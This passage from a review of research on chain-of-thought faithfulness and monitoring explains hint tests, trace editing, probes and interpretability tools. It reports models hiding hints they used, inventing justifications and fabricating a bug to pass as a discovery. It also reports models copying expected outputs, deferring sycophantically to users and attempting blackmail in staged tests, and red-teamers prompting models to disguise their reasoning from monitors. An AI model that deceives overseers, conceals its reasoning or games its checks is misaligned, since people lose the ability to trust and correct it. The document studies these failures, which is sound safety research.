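|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 19.9% | 24.7% | 74.9% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 16.5% | 18.0% | 43.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 17.4% | 17.7% | 27.8% |

Always answering zero would score about 15%, so the models could barely solve the long problems without a relevant trace. The trace hardly mattered on short problems. The model that wrote unrelated traces solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, but its accuracy fell to 30% at eleven. This fits the argument, which applies only to tasks that are hard for the model. A stronger model may not need a trace to solve the same task.

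A model can need its trace to reach the right answer even if the trace isn't a valid derivation. The model with partly scrambled traces never wrote a trace that passed the checker, but on problems with 15 operations it did three times as well as the model without traces. The later sentences in the scrambled traces were intact, so this doesn't show that the scrambled words caused the improvement.

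Even the model trained only on correct traces became less reliable outside its training range. The share of its correct answers that came with invalid traces rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 31.6% at 23. In about half of the invalid traces at 23 operations, a reader could find the errors only by comparing the trace with the problem. Puduppully and colleagues did not measure faithfulness, and an invalid trace might accurately record a faulty calculation that happened to give the right result. Still, a right answer and a trace that looks correct are weaker evidence of sound reasoning when the task is harder than those the model trained on.

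The argument also doesn't imply that a trace is complete. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a trace may contain only harmless-looking reasoning while the incriminating reasoning happens outside it. Their argument covers calculations too long for one pass, but deferring to a professor takes very little calculation. Similarly, an agent might need pages of reasoning to repair a program but could decide to copy the expected outputs without writing any reasoning down.

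### Working memory or explanation

Barez, Wu and colleagues argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that written rationales are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation of a model. They also surveyed papers on chain of thought. Li and colleagues report that roughly a quarter of those papers treated the written reasoning as evidence that a model was interpretable.

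Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) suggest in *State over Tokens* that a trace might be working memory that the model writes for its own later use. They ask the reader to imagine solving a problem in a room with a whiteboard. The reader's memory resets every ten seconds, and there is time to add only one word before each reset. The words on the board would let the reader continue the work, but they would omit most of the thinking and might use a private code.

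Their mathematical example is a program that calculates the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each term depends on all the earlier ones. To calculate 42, it first has to write down 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14, but those numbers don't reveal the formula, and few people would call them an explanation of 42. The program could also add 10 to each number when writing it and subtract 10 when reading it back. The board would then show 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24, and a reader who took those numbers literally would be wrong about all of them.

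This shows that a necessary trace could be incomplete or mean something other than it appears to, but not how often real traces are like that. Levy and colleagues concede that training on human language may make models more likely to use words in roughly their usual sense. Korbak and colleagues go further and hold that people can understand these traces by default. Both groups accept that a trace can be essential to the answer and still leave things out, so they mainly disagree about how far to trust the ordinary meaning of the words.

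An agent's working memory can be good evidence even when it explains the agent's behavior poorly. If the agent's notes contain a hidden answer string before it has done any work that could reveal that string, it probably had access to the answer, whatever the surrounding sentences mean.

### Monitorability

Many verifiers only need to know whether an agent cheated, not how the model arrived at each decision. For them the relevant property is *monitorability*, which is how well a reader of a system's reasoning and actions can predict a stated property of its behaviour. Monitorability therefore always depends on the particular reader and the particular behaviour. Li and colleagues also require the reader to do better than a simple baseline on cases that were not used to develop the method.

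Monitorability is a weaker property than faithfulness because it requires nothing of the model's internal process. If a model wrote the same meaningless phrase whenever it cheated, its cheating would be easy to monitor. An investigator who has to explain why an agent deleted a database needs more than this, because a reliable warning sign may not show the cause.

Faithfulness doesn't guarantee monitorability either, since the reader may fail to understand an accurate trace. In the study of security flaws that included the null-character claim, Li and colleagues gave AI judges the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer. The judges graded 42% of one model's analyses correctly, whereas labelling every analysis "correct" would have scored 53%. Two people with the same material agreed moderately well. The judges' main weakness was in assessing the material they already had,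 so more faithful traces would not have fixed it.

A good monitoring score can also come from something other than the reasoning. In another of their tests, some prompts claimed that an expert endorsed a wrong option, and GPT-5.4 had to identify the cases where this had changed the model's answer. It was right in all 22 cases. But the changed answers all matched the expert's option and the other answers were all correct, so a rule based only on the final answer would also have scored 22 out of 22. To find out what the trace contributes, a verifier has to run the same monitor without it.

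## Experiments that alter the prompt or the reasoning

Researchers test what a model would have answered with a different prompt or different reasoning by planting a hint in the prompt, editing the reasoning trace or asking a related question, and then comparing the answers. Many published faithfulness percentages come from experiments like these.

### Planting a hint

In an early and influential experiment from 2023, Turpin and colleagues added features to prompts, such as a supposed expert's opinion, to push models towards a particular answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that these features changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them.

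*the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains the logic of an experiment by Turpin and colleagues, who compared similar cases that differed in the biasing feature. Because none of the traces mentioned the feature, they could treat the reasoning as roughly constant. If the answer changes while the reasoning stays the same, the reasoning can't be the only route from the question to the answer. But two traces that both omit the feature may still differ elsewhere, as in the earlier prime-number example, where the hint influenced the answer through a false claim about 57.

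In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied six kinds of hint to multiple-choice exam questions, and later studies have copied their design. Young's version has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question without a hint and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. Keep the run only if the answer changed and the new answer is the hinted one.
4. Check whether the reasoning in the kept runs acknowledges the hint. The share that does is the faithfulness rate.

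According to Young, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using hints in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When reinforcement learning made models use hints more often, the models acknowledged this in less than 2% of cases.

### What "25% faithful" counts

Suppose a researcher runs the test on ten questions with options A to D, and the hint is always that a professor favours B, a wrong answer.

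| Runs | Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint | Trace mentions the professor | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | B | Yes | Yes |
| 2, 3 and 4 | A, C and D | B | No | Yes |
| 5 | A | C | No | No |
| 6 | B | B | No | No |
| 7 and 8 | A | A | Yes | No |
| 9 and 10 | C | C | No | No |

Only the first four runs count toward the rate, and one of them mentions the professor, so the model is "25% faithful". The hint changed the answer without being mentioned in three of the ten runs, so the rate doesn't mean that 75% of the model's reasoning is unfaithful. It also ignores the two traces that mention the professor and then reject his answer.

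The faithfulness rate can fall even when the model silently changes fewer answers. If a new version followed the professor only twice and never mentioned him, the rate would fall from 25% to zero, although silently changed answers would fall from three to two.

The uncounted runs, in which the model keeps its answer, are usually the majority. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* found that models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67–76% of cases, and that many models often failed to mention the cue in those cases too. Earlier studies had treated such runs as faithful by default. The omission is harder to interpret in these runs, however, because a model that ignored the cue has less reason to mention it.

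Some of the counted runs may not belong in the count, because a model can change its answer by chance. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025), METR checked for this by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 hard science questions twice, without any hints. The model got 52 wrong the first time and answered 16 of those correctly the second time. In a test whose hints point to the right answer, those 16 runs would look like silent use of a hint. If one of the three silent changes in the table had been a coincidence, the faithfulness rate would be one in three. The problem should be smaller with Young's hints, which point to wrong options, because a model that reconsiders is more likely to move towards the right answer than towards one particular wrong one.

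### Twelve open models

Young ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six hints. The hints included a Stanford professor's opinion, a claim that the model had given the same answer before, and an answer key that someone had supposedly obtained without authorisation. One hint only reordered the options, and Young left it out of the main results. With the other five, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found an acknowledgement of the hint in 69.7% of those traces. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

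Young's figures aren't comparable with the much lower ones from Chen and colleagues. For DeepSeek-R1, Young reports 74.8%, almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain the difference.

Two models with nearly the same faithfulness rate can also differ in how often they follow a hint without acknowledging it. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints it followed and MiniMax-M2.5 acknowledged 73.1%. Each model had 2,490 runs with a hint in the text, and R1 followed the hint in 1,193 of them and MiniMax in 554. R1 therefore followed a hint without acknowledging it in about 12% of these runs, and MiniMax in about 6%. For all 12 models together, the figure is about 10%. Someone deciding how far to trust a model's answers would probably want this percentage as well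 as the faithfulness rate.

Young found little relation between a model's size and its faithfulness. Two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%. Young infers that training matters more than size, which is plausible, but the 12 models differ in many ways and the study didn't vary their training.

### The same traces under different classifiers

The last step of a hint test requires someone, or something, to decide whether a trace acknowledges the hint. In a companion paper, Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 traces. The first searched for telltale phrases, such as "the professor suggested". The second ran the same search and passed any trace without a match to a panel of three AI judges. The third was Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. Their overall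 rates were 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. (Young's breakdown by type of hint implies about 82% for the phrase search, so the first figure is doubtful.)

The gap between the second and third classifiers depends heavily on the hint:

| Hint | Changed answers | Phrase search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's own earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
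| An answer in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The grader's expected answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| A stolen answer key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% |

A model might note in its trace that a professor favours B, then work through the problem and choose B. The phrase search counts this trace as faithful once it finds the mention of the professor, and no judge then reviews it. Sonnet may reject the same trace because it presents the calculation as the reason for the answer. For the professor hint, Sonnet rejected 883 traces that the phrase search and panel had accepted, and accepted only two that they had rejected.

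Raw agreement between the two classifiers on that hint was 56.5%, which sounds better than it is. Two classifiers that accepted 97.3% and 53.9% of traces at random would agree on

0.973 × 0.539 + 0.027 × 0.461 = 53.7%

of them. A standard correction for chance, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement beyond chance by the largest possible amount: (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06. On this scale 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

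The choice of classifier also changes which model ranks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the phrase search and panel but seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. *Lie to Me* describes the relative rankings as stable across the two classifiers, which is hard to reconcile with these shifts.

Neither classifier has a known error rate, because Young compared them with each other and not with human labels. Young also cut the traces the panel read to 4,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 tokens, and most of the models typically wrote more than that. A verifier who reads that a model is "80% faithful" should ask for the classifier's exact instructions, and should probably ignore comparisons between studies that used different instructions.

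### Thinking text and final answers

Many models write a long passage of reasoning and then a short answer for the user. A verifier who has only the answers will miss most of the acknowledgements. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both parts for keywords in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint:

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
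|---|---|---|
| Thinking text mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Thinking text doesn't mention it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

When the thinking text mentioned the hint, the answer left it out 63% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of thinking texts mentioned the hint, but none of its 819 answers did.

Young compares this pattern to deliberate deception but concedes that some of it may be ordinary tidying. In most of the extreme cases, the whole answer was a single letter because the prompt had asked the model to select exactly one option. An answer of "C" omits all reasons, including any honest ones. The 55.4% figure is therefore good evidence that final answers are a poor record of reasoning, but much weaker evidence that models hide things.

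A few of the cases are more troubling. On a question about patients with diabetes, DeepSeek-R1's thinking text supported option B, but the model followed a hint and chose D. In its answer, the model justified D by claiming that these patients produce more dilute urine, an argument that appears nowhere in the thinking text. Someone who saw only the answer would have read a medical explanation with no sign of the hint. Young found this while reading roughly 60 cases by hand and doesn't estimate how common such invented arguments are.

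The keyword search misses paraphrases, and it can also produce false matches because its list includes everyday words such as "consistent", "source", "pattern" and "evaluation". A trace thousands of words long could easily contain one of these without referring to the hint, which would inflate the figures for the thinking text more than those for the short answers.

### What silence about a hint means

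A trace that omits the professor gives an incomplete account of why the model chose its answer, but the omission doesn't show that the model tried to deceive anyone. Zaman and Srivastava object that hint tests set too strict a standard, because the tests rest on the assumption that a model's internal computation can be written out as a step-by-step story. Any short account of a large parallel computation will leave things out, possibly including something that influenced the answer.

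Another, simpler explanation for many of these omissions is that a model needs no reasoning to use a hint that states the answer, so it has no need to write about the hint. METR tested this on three hints from Anthropic's evaluations: a professor's opinion, a metadata tag and a grading function that accepted only one answer. Given only the hint and no room to reason, all the models tested put at least 99% probability on the hinted answer.

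This limits what hint tests can show about complicated misconduct, but they are still relevant to simpler behaviour. Flattering a user, favouring a job applicant of a particular background and copying an answer from a file are, like using a hint, easy to do without reasoning. The test results suggest that when a trace doesn't mention such behaviour, that is only weak evidence that it didn't happen.

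### Hints that take work to use

METR's August 2025 study asked whether traces become more informative when a hint is harder to use. Its researchers changed the test in several ways:

- They replaced multiple-choice questions with difficult maths problems whose answers are whole numbers, which makes a lucky guess very unlikely. For each model they kept only problems it had failed in all ten attempts without a clue.
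- They wrote clues of varying difficulty. Some stated the answer, and others hid it in a calculation or a riddle, for instance a software note giving the answer as the length of a sentence plus 4,002.
- They measured how much probability each model put on the clued answer when it had to respond at once. If this was 1% or less, they classed the clue as one that requires reasoning.
- They instructed the models strongly to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time.

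METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B. In 21,272 runs with clues that required reasoning, it found only three in which the trace plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue.

That result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The trace is false about where the numbers came from, but it counts as faithful under the relaxed definition because it shows every step. Under a strict definition that required the trace to acknowledge the clue, the models weren't reliably faithful even with difficult clues. The relaxed definition may still suit an investigator, who would notice an unexplained calculation in an unrelated geometry problem.

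METR also tested whether OpenAI's o3 could detect that a model had used a clue, given the problem, the trace and the answer but not the clue itself. It flagged 99.3% of the runs with a clue and correctly did not flag 96.2% of the others. It still flagged about 99% of runs with easy clues, where traces were often unfaithful. This is the best evidence that a trace that fails a hint test can still be useful to a monitor.

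The detector's flags would be less reliable when clue use is rare. If 10 of 1,000 runs used a clue, the detector would flag nearly all 10 and about 38 of the other 990, so only about one flag in five would be correct.

The detector's accuracy may also be overstated, because the runs with clues came from problems that the model couldn't solve and the runs without clues came from problems that it could. The detector might partly be recognising when a model is struggling with a hard problem. METR acknowledges that the two groups of prompts differed, and that real monitoring has to separate good and bad conduct on the same kind of task.

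Professional red-teamers spent 119 hours writing prompts meant to make the models hide their use of clues. The prompts produced some unfaithful traces when the clues were easy but didn't change the results for hard clues, and the disguised traces looked odd enough for the detector to catch. One prompt told the model to think like a caveman who feels answers from trees and stars, and the model still wrote out the arithmetic. However, METR tried only prompting, and a model that learned to disguise its reasoning during training might produce more natural-looking traces. METR says it did not design the study to establish when traces support confident conclusions in real settings.

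### Editing the reasoning

Hint tests change the prompt and leave the reasoning to the model. Trace-editing tests change the reasoning itself. Lanham and colleagues developed several in 2023, which Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, summarises. Suppose a model's trace for a shopping problem reads "3 apples at 40 cents cost 120 cents, and a 50-cent bag makes 170". A researcher can do four things with it:

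- *Cut it short.* The researcher removes some or all of the reasoning and asks for the answer. If the model still answers 170, it may not have needed the missing part.
- *Add a mistake.* The researcher changes 120 to 130. A model that relies on the trace should now answer 180.
- *Paraphrase it.* The researcher rewords the steps without changing their meaning. The answer should stay the same, unless the model was relying on something in the exact wording.
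- *Replace it with filler.* The researcher substitutes meaningless text of similar length. If the answer survives, the content of the reasoning was unnecessary.

According to Young, Lanham and colleagues applied such tests to Claude models and found that the reasoning affected the answer considerably more on some tasks than on others. A result from one kind of task is therefore weak evidence about another.

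Mehta used the first test on four models from late 2025, with 100 school maths problems. When the models had to respond without reasoning, their answers changed in 54% of cases for GPT-5.2, 44% for DeepSeek-v3.2, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26% for Gemini-3-flash. Mehta counts these cases as faithful.

Comparing a model's answers with and without its reasoning measures whether the model needed the reasoning. A model that reaches the same answer both ways may still have used the reasoning when it had it, just as someone who knows 12 × 12 by heart may still work it out on paper when asked to. Easy problems will therefore tend to make any capable model look unfaithful. A changed answer is ambiguous too, since the demand for a bare number may itself affect the model.

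Another of Mehta's results shows that such scores can be unreliable. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 27% to 89% when the study sampled five traces for each problem instead of one. The test scores each trace separately, so sampling more of them should not change the average. A measurement fault seems more likely than a change in the model. If the software that extracts answers picked up the wrong number from a long response, the two answers being compared would differ, and the test would count the trace as faithful. The model's 78% accuracy on school maths, against 98% for DeepSeek-v3.2, also suggests that extraction went wrong.

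A model's uncertainty can confound measures based on probabilities. Jia and colleagues recorded how far a model's answer shifted when it had no access to the prompt. For one model trained to repair programs, the size of the shift depended strongly on how uncertain the model initially was about its answer. A large shift could therefore reflect uncertainty instead of a shortcut from the prompt to the answer.

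Hand-made edits also add text to the trace that the model might never have written. The model may correct a planted mistake without mentioning it, which would look the same as ignoring the trace. Resampling avoids this by having the model write the alternative from a chosen step onwards.

Du and colleagues used this method in their study of consequential steps, with 50 continuations from each point in a trace. With 50 continuations, an estimated probability near one half has a standard error of about 7 points, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 10 points. Their threshold for calling a step consequential was a 10-point effect, but an apparent effect of that size at a single step could easily be noise. Reducing the standard error of each estimate to 1 point would take 2,500 continuations for every step the researcher wants to examine.

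### Predicting answers to changed questions

If a stated reason is the real one, it should help a reader predict what the model will do when the reason no longer applies. Suppose a model says a contract is invalid because nobody signed it. A reader would expect it to accept a signed copy of the same contract. If it rejects the signed copy too, the missing signatures weren't the whole reason.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turn this idea into a test. A second model, the simulator, reads the original question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts the first model's answer to a changed question. The researchers then repeat the prediction without the reasoning. The difference in accuracy measures how much the reasoning helps the simulator, and it is negative if the reasoning misleads it.

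The researchers changed the questions in two ways. In some cases, they removed a cue, such as the user's opinion, from the original prompt. In others, they had a language model write a related question, which might ask for the least likely option instead of the most likely, or replace a mixture of minerals with a mixture of gases.

Hase and Potts then trained models on the test, rewarding traces that led the simulator to predict correctly and penalising traces that didn't. When a trace failed, the model rewrote it to state the cue's influence, and the researchers added the rewritten trace to the training data if the simulator then predicted correctly. The training also penalised traces that cited a cue as an influence when it had made no difference.

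The gains were large for cues. On a set of logic problems, the simulator had detected 12% of the cases in which a cue changed gpt-oss-120b's answer. After the model was trained, the simulator detected 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Training left the model as sycophantic as before but made the sycophancy visible in its reasoning. In one example, a user asked whether it had been wrong to eat her husband's doughnut and said she thought not. Before training, the model's reasoning mentioned her opinion but then argued that eating the doughnut was a minor matter, without disclosing that her view had decided the answer. After training, the reasoning concluded that she had been wrong, then stated that the model would adapt its answer to her view.

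The gains were much smaller for general questions, where accuracy rose by about two points. On two of the four datasets, the improvement came from more predictable answers, not more informative reasoning. There was no gain on a broad knowledge exam. Hase and Potts also tried cues that argue against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. On a scale that combines sensitivity and specificity, training raised the simulator's score from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one.

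Training therefore helps with influences that resemble the ones in the training data. Its effect carried over to new cues that favour an answer, but not from cues to general questions or the reverse. If a developer reports training a model this way, a verifier has some reason to expect the model to admit deferring to a user, but little reason to expect it to disclose other influences.

### Contradictions without a planted hint

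Planted hints are artificial, and a model might respond to them differently than to influences in ordinary use. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything. Hase and Potts describe the method as a natural change of wording, such as asking whether A is less than B and then whether B is greater than A. Both questions have the same correct answer, so if a model answers yes to one and no to the other, one of the two traces must support a false conclusion.

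A single contradiction could be a random error. It is better evidence of unfaithfulness if the model repeatedly gives the same pair of answers and supports each with different facts or standards. Something other than the stated arguments, perhaps a tendency to answer yes, would then better explain the answers.

Such responses made up a fairly small share of the total. The finding supports the worry that unfaithful reasoning happens outside artificial tests, but not the claim that it is typical. The method also detects only influences that produce contradictions. A model with a consistent bias towards one brand would not contradict itself, however the researcher worded the question.

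### The access each test requires

Many of these tests are out of reach for a verifier who has only a folder of transcripts.

| Access | Possible tests |
|---|---|
| Delivered traces only | Scoring the traces again with another classifier; comparing thinking text with final answers; looking for contradictions between related runs |
| Ability to query the model | Hint tests; reworded and changed questions; asking for an answer without reasoning |
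| Control of the reasoning text | Cutting, paraphrasing or replacing the reasoning; adding mistakes; resampling from a chosen step |

A verifier who has only the delivered traces can also check someone else's hint test, but needs every pair of runs, including those in which the answer didn't change. With only the pairs in which it changed, the verifier can recalculate the developer's faithfulness rate but not how often the hint changed an answer without being mentioned in the reasoning. A detector like METR's also needs only the text, but its error rates on an agent's programming logs are unknown.

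A verifier with query access can run a new hint test if the service offers the same version of the model. For the date program, the verifier could leave the published fix in a notes file in half the runs and see whether the agent's code changes and whether its reasoning mentions the file. The service also has to return the raw reasoning, since a summary might drop the one sentence that mentions the hint. Asking for an answer without reasoning works only if the verifier can switch the reasoning off, because otherwise the model may produce hidden reasoning before it replies.

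To edit the reasoning, a verifier must be able to insert text into the model's trace and have the model continue from there. Anyone with the hardware can do this with an open model. With a closed model, the developer must either allow it or run the experiment for the verifier. If the developer runs it, the verifier again depends on records that someone else produced.

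## Measurements inside the model

In some of Young's cases, neither the thinking text nor the answer appeared to mention the hint that the model had followed. Rereading a trace won't reveal an influence that it leaves out. Researchers who have access to the model can also examine its activations, the internal values that it computes for each token.

### Probes, attribution graphs and interventions

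The model in the earlier example answers 57 because a professor favours it, but writes that 57 has no factors. Researchers could check this written explanation against the model's activations in several ways.

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a fact from a model's activations. Researchers train it on runs where they know the fact, test it on other runs, and then apply it at successive points in a trace. If the probe predicts 57 before the model has written anything about factors, the written argument may have come after the choice.

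An *attribution graph* is a diagram of the computation behind one output. To build it, researchers break the activations into features, which are patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as numbers ending in 6. They then calculate how strongly each feature contributed to later features and to the output. A strong path from the professor's opinion to 57 would be evidence against the written explanation.

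An *activation intervention* changes some of the activations during a run without changing the prompt. If suppressing the pattern for the professor's opinion changes the answer to 59, that pattern influenced the answer. A probe can't establish this, because the professor's opinion is in the prompt and a probe could probably detect it even if it had no effect on the answer.

### When the answer becomes readable

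*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared when a model's final answer first becomes readable from its activations with when the text reaches that answer. The study used two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, and two sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science problems.

Three methods predicted the final answer at successive points in each trace. A probe used the model's activations up to that point. In forced answering, the model had to choose an option immediately. A separate language model, the monitor, read the text so far and named the option the reasoning had reached, or replied "N/A" if there was none.

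On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA, all three methods started much lower and improved more gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch by comparing how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose over the trace. Zero means that they rose together:

| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
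| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The effect of difficulty is clear for DeepSeek-R1 and weaker for GPT-OSS. Difficulty also depends on the model. On the same MMLU questions, the probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1 started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace.

Boppana and colleagues call the mismatch "performative" reasoning. In one example, the probe predicted R1's answer to a history question with over 90% confidence before the trace began. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed the same.

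"Performative" may be too strong a word for this. The monitor had to wait until the text settled on an answer, but the probe could detect that the model was leaning towards one. A model that favoured an answer from the start and then genuinely checked it would produce the same gap. The result still shows that a trace can be a poor record of when an answer emerged.

An answer that a probe can read early can still change. On a question about Python 3, the probe's confidence in option B, which would be right for Python 2, rose to 90%. At step 38 the difference between the versions came up in the reasoning trace, and both the trace and the probe's reading moved to another option. Reversals seem uncommon on easy questions. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, it kept 97% of its MMLU performance and used 68% fewer tokens.

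Phrases such as "wait, let me reconsider" carry some information about the model's uncertainty. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. These traces had 0.020 reconsiderations, realisations or backtracks per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. A single "wait" is weak evidence of uncertainty, because even the most confident traces contained some of these phrases. Its timing is also unreliable. R1's reconsiderations on MMLU tended to follow shifts in the probe's reading, but this pattern didn't hold on GPQA, and for GPT-OSS the order was reversed.

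Du and colleagues found a similar result by resampling responses from small Qwen models, without reading activations. With thinking mode on, one model was more likely than not to reach the right answer from the first step onwards in 61% of its responses, compared with 24% with thinking mode off. But only 12.4% of the thinking model's incorrect responses were on course for their wrong answer from the start, while 59% drifted towards it gradually. This gives investigators more reason to think that the reasoning mattered in a failure than in an easy success.

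### Calculations as done and as described

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used attribution graphs to compare Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation with its written explanation. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the rough size of the sum and another worked out its last digit. Asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That explanation is plausible and its arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't describe the paths in the graph.

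In another example, the model had to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and round down, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. The graph showed the model working backwards from the suggested 4 to a cosine that would fit, 0.8. The model then wrote 0.8 as though it had calculated it. A reader with a calculator could discover that the cosine was wrong, but not that the model had chosen it to match the user's answer.

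These individual cases can't show how often models do this. An attribution graph also describes a simplified replacement for the model, which may differ from the model itself. Lindsey and colleagues supported their graphs with interventions, but they report that the method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

In a later Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a tool to look for intermediate steps that a model never writes down. For each token in the model's vocabulary, they calculated the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to write that token, now or later, averaged over 1,000 prompts. Comparing the activations in a new run with these directions gives a ranked list of words.

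Claude Opus 4.5 answered "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7" with 49 without writing any working. In the lens, 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42 some layers later, and finally 49. A transcript with no written steps is therefore poor evidence that the model took no intermediate steps.

Interventions showed that the model can use such unwritten steps. Gurnee and colleagues asked it for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, a swap produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on Claude Haiku 4.5.

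Written reasoning seems to replace some of this internal computation. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten most active lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. Scores on school maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. This fits the earlier evidence that a model can do part of a calculation in its written steps.

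### Concepts missing from the text

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to safety tests. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code, then inserted a fake one and presented it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the lens when the model switched from looking for a bug to inserting one, and "fake" appeared as it wrote the word "add", before its text mentioned deception.

In another experiment, the researchers wrote the opening of Claude Sonnet 4.5's response, committing it to an option it had earlier rejected. "BUT" then appeared strongly in the lens, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option. A reader would have seen a one-sided argument with no sign of the conflict. However, the forced opening makes this an artificial case.

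Sometimes the text and the activations agreed. When Sonnet 4.5 faced a staged opportunity to blackmail an executive, it stated in 71% of runs that the situation was a test. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", it said this in 3% of runs, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Recognising the test had therefore helped to prevent blackmail. It wasn't the only reason, because the model still declined in most of the altered runs, often on ethical grounds.

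Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens gives a list of words without the relations between them. "Fake" seems to refer to the model's own fabrication in the bug case and to the scenario in the blackmail test. The reader has to infer what the word refers to from the context, so a verifier shown only a word list could easily mistake suspicion of a test for an intention to deceive.

### Information the model has but doesn't use

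Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, then swapped the model's internal direction for the passage's language with the direction for another language. When they swapped Spanish for French and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was readable inside the model during both tasks, but the swap affected only the question about the author. To claim that a readable concept influenced an answer, researchers have to intervene on the task that produced that answer.

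In a further test, the researchers split the activation pattern for a concept into the part that the lens reads and the remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the pattern's variance. Swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely replies in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. A probe trained on the whole pattern could therefore be accurate while relying mostly on information that has little effect on what the model reports.

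The lens can also miss information that the model uses. The model continued a passage with line breaks at roughly the right width, but numbers appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked for the length of a line. Gurnee and colleagues therefore don't claim that the lens is sufficient for monitoring, and they warn that it might not show well-practised misbehaviour. If a developer reports that such a tool found no sign of deception, the verifier should ask how often the tool detects known cases of deception.

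### Translating activations into sentences

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a tool that describes activations in full sentences. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a description. A second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate recovery, which they measure as

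fraction of variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation),

where both errors are mean squared errors. Their tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The measure doesn't require a description to be true, because any wording that the reconstructor can decode will do.

The descriptions can still provide useful leads. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers followed this lead and confirmed it in the training data, where they found faulty examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language.

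The researchers also tested a description by intervening on the model. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the descriptions mentioned "rabbit" as a planned rhyme before the second line began. The researchers changed the rabbit theme in the descriptions to a mouse theme, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

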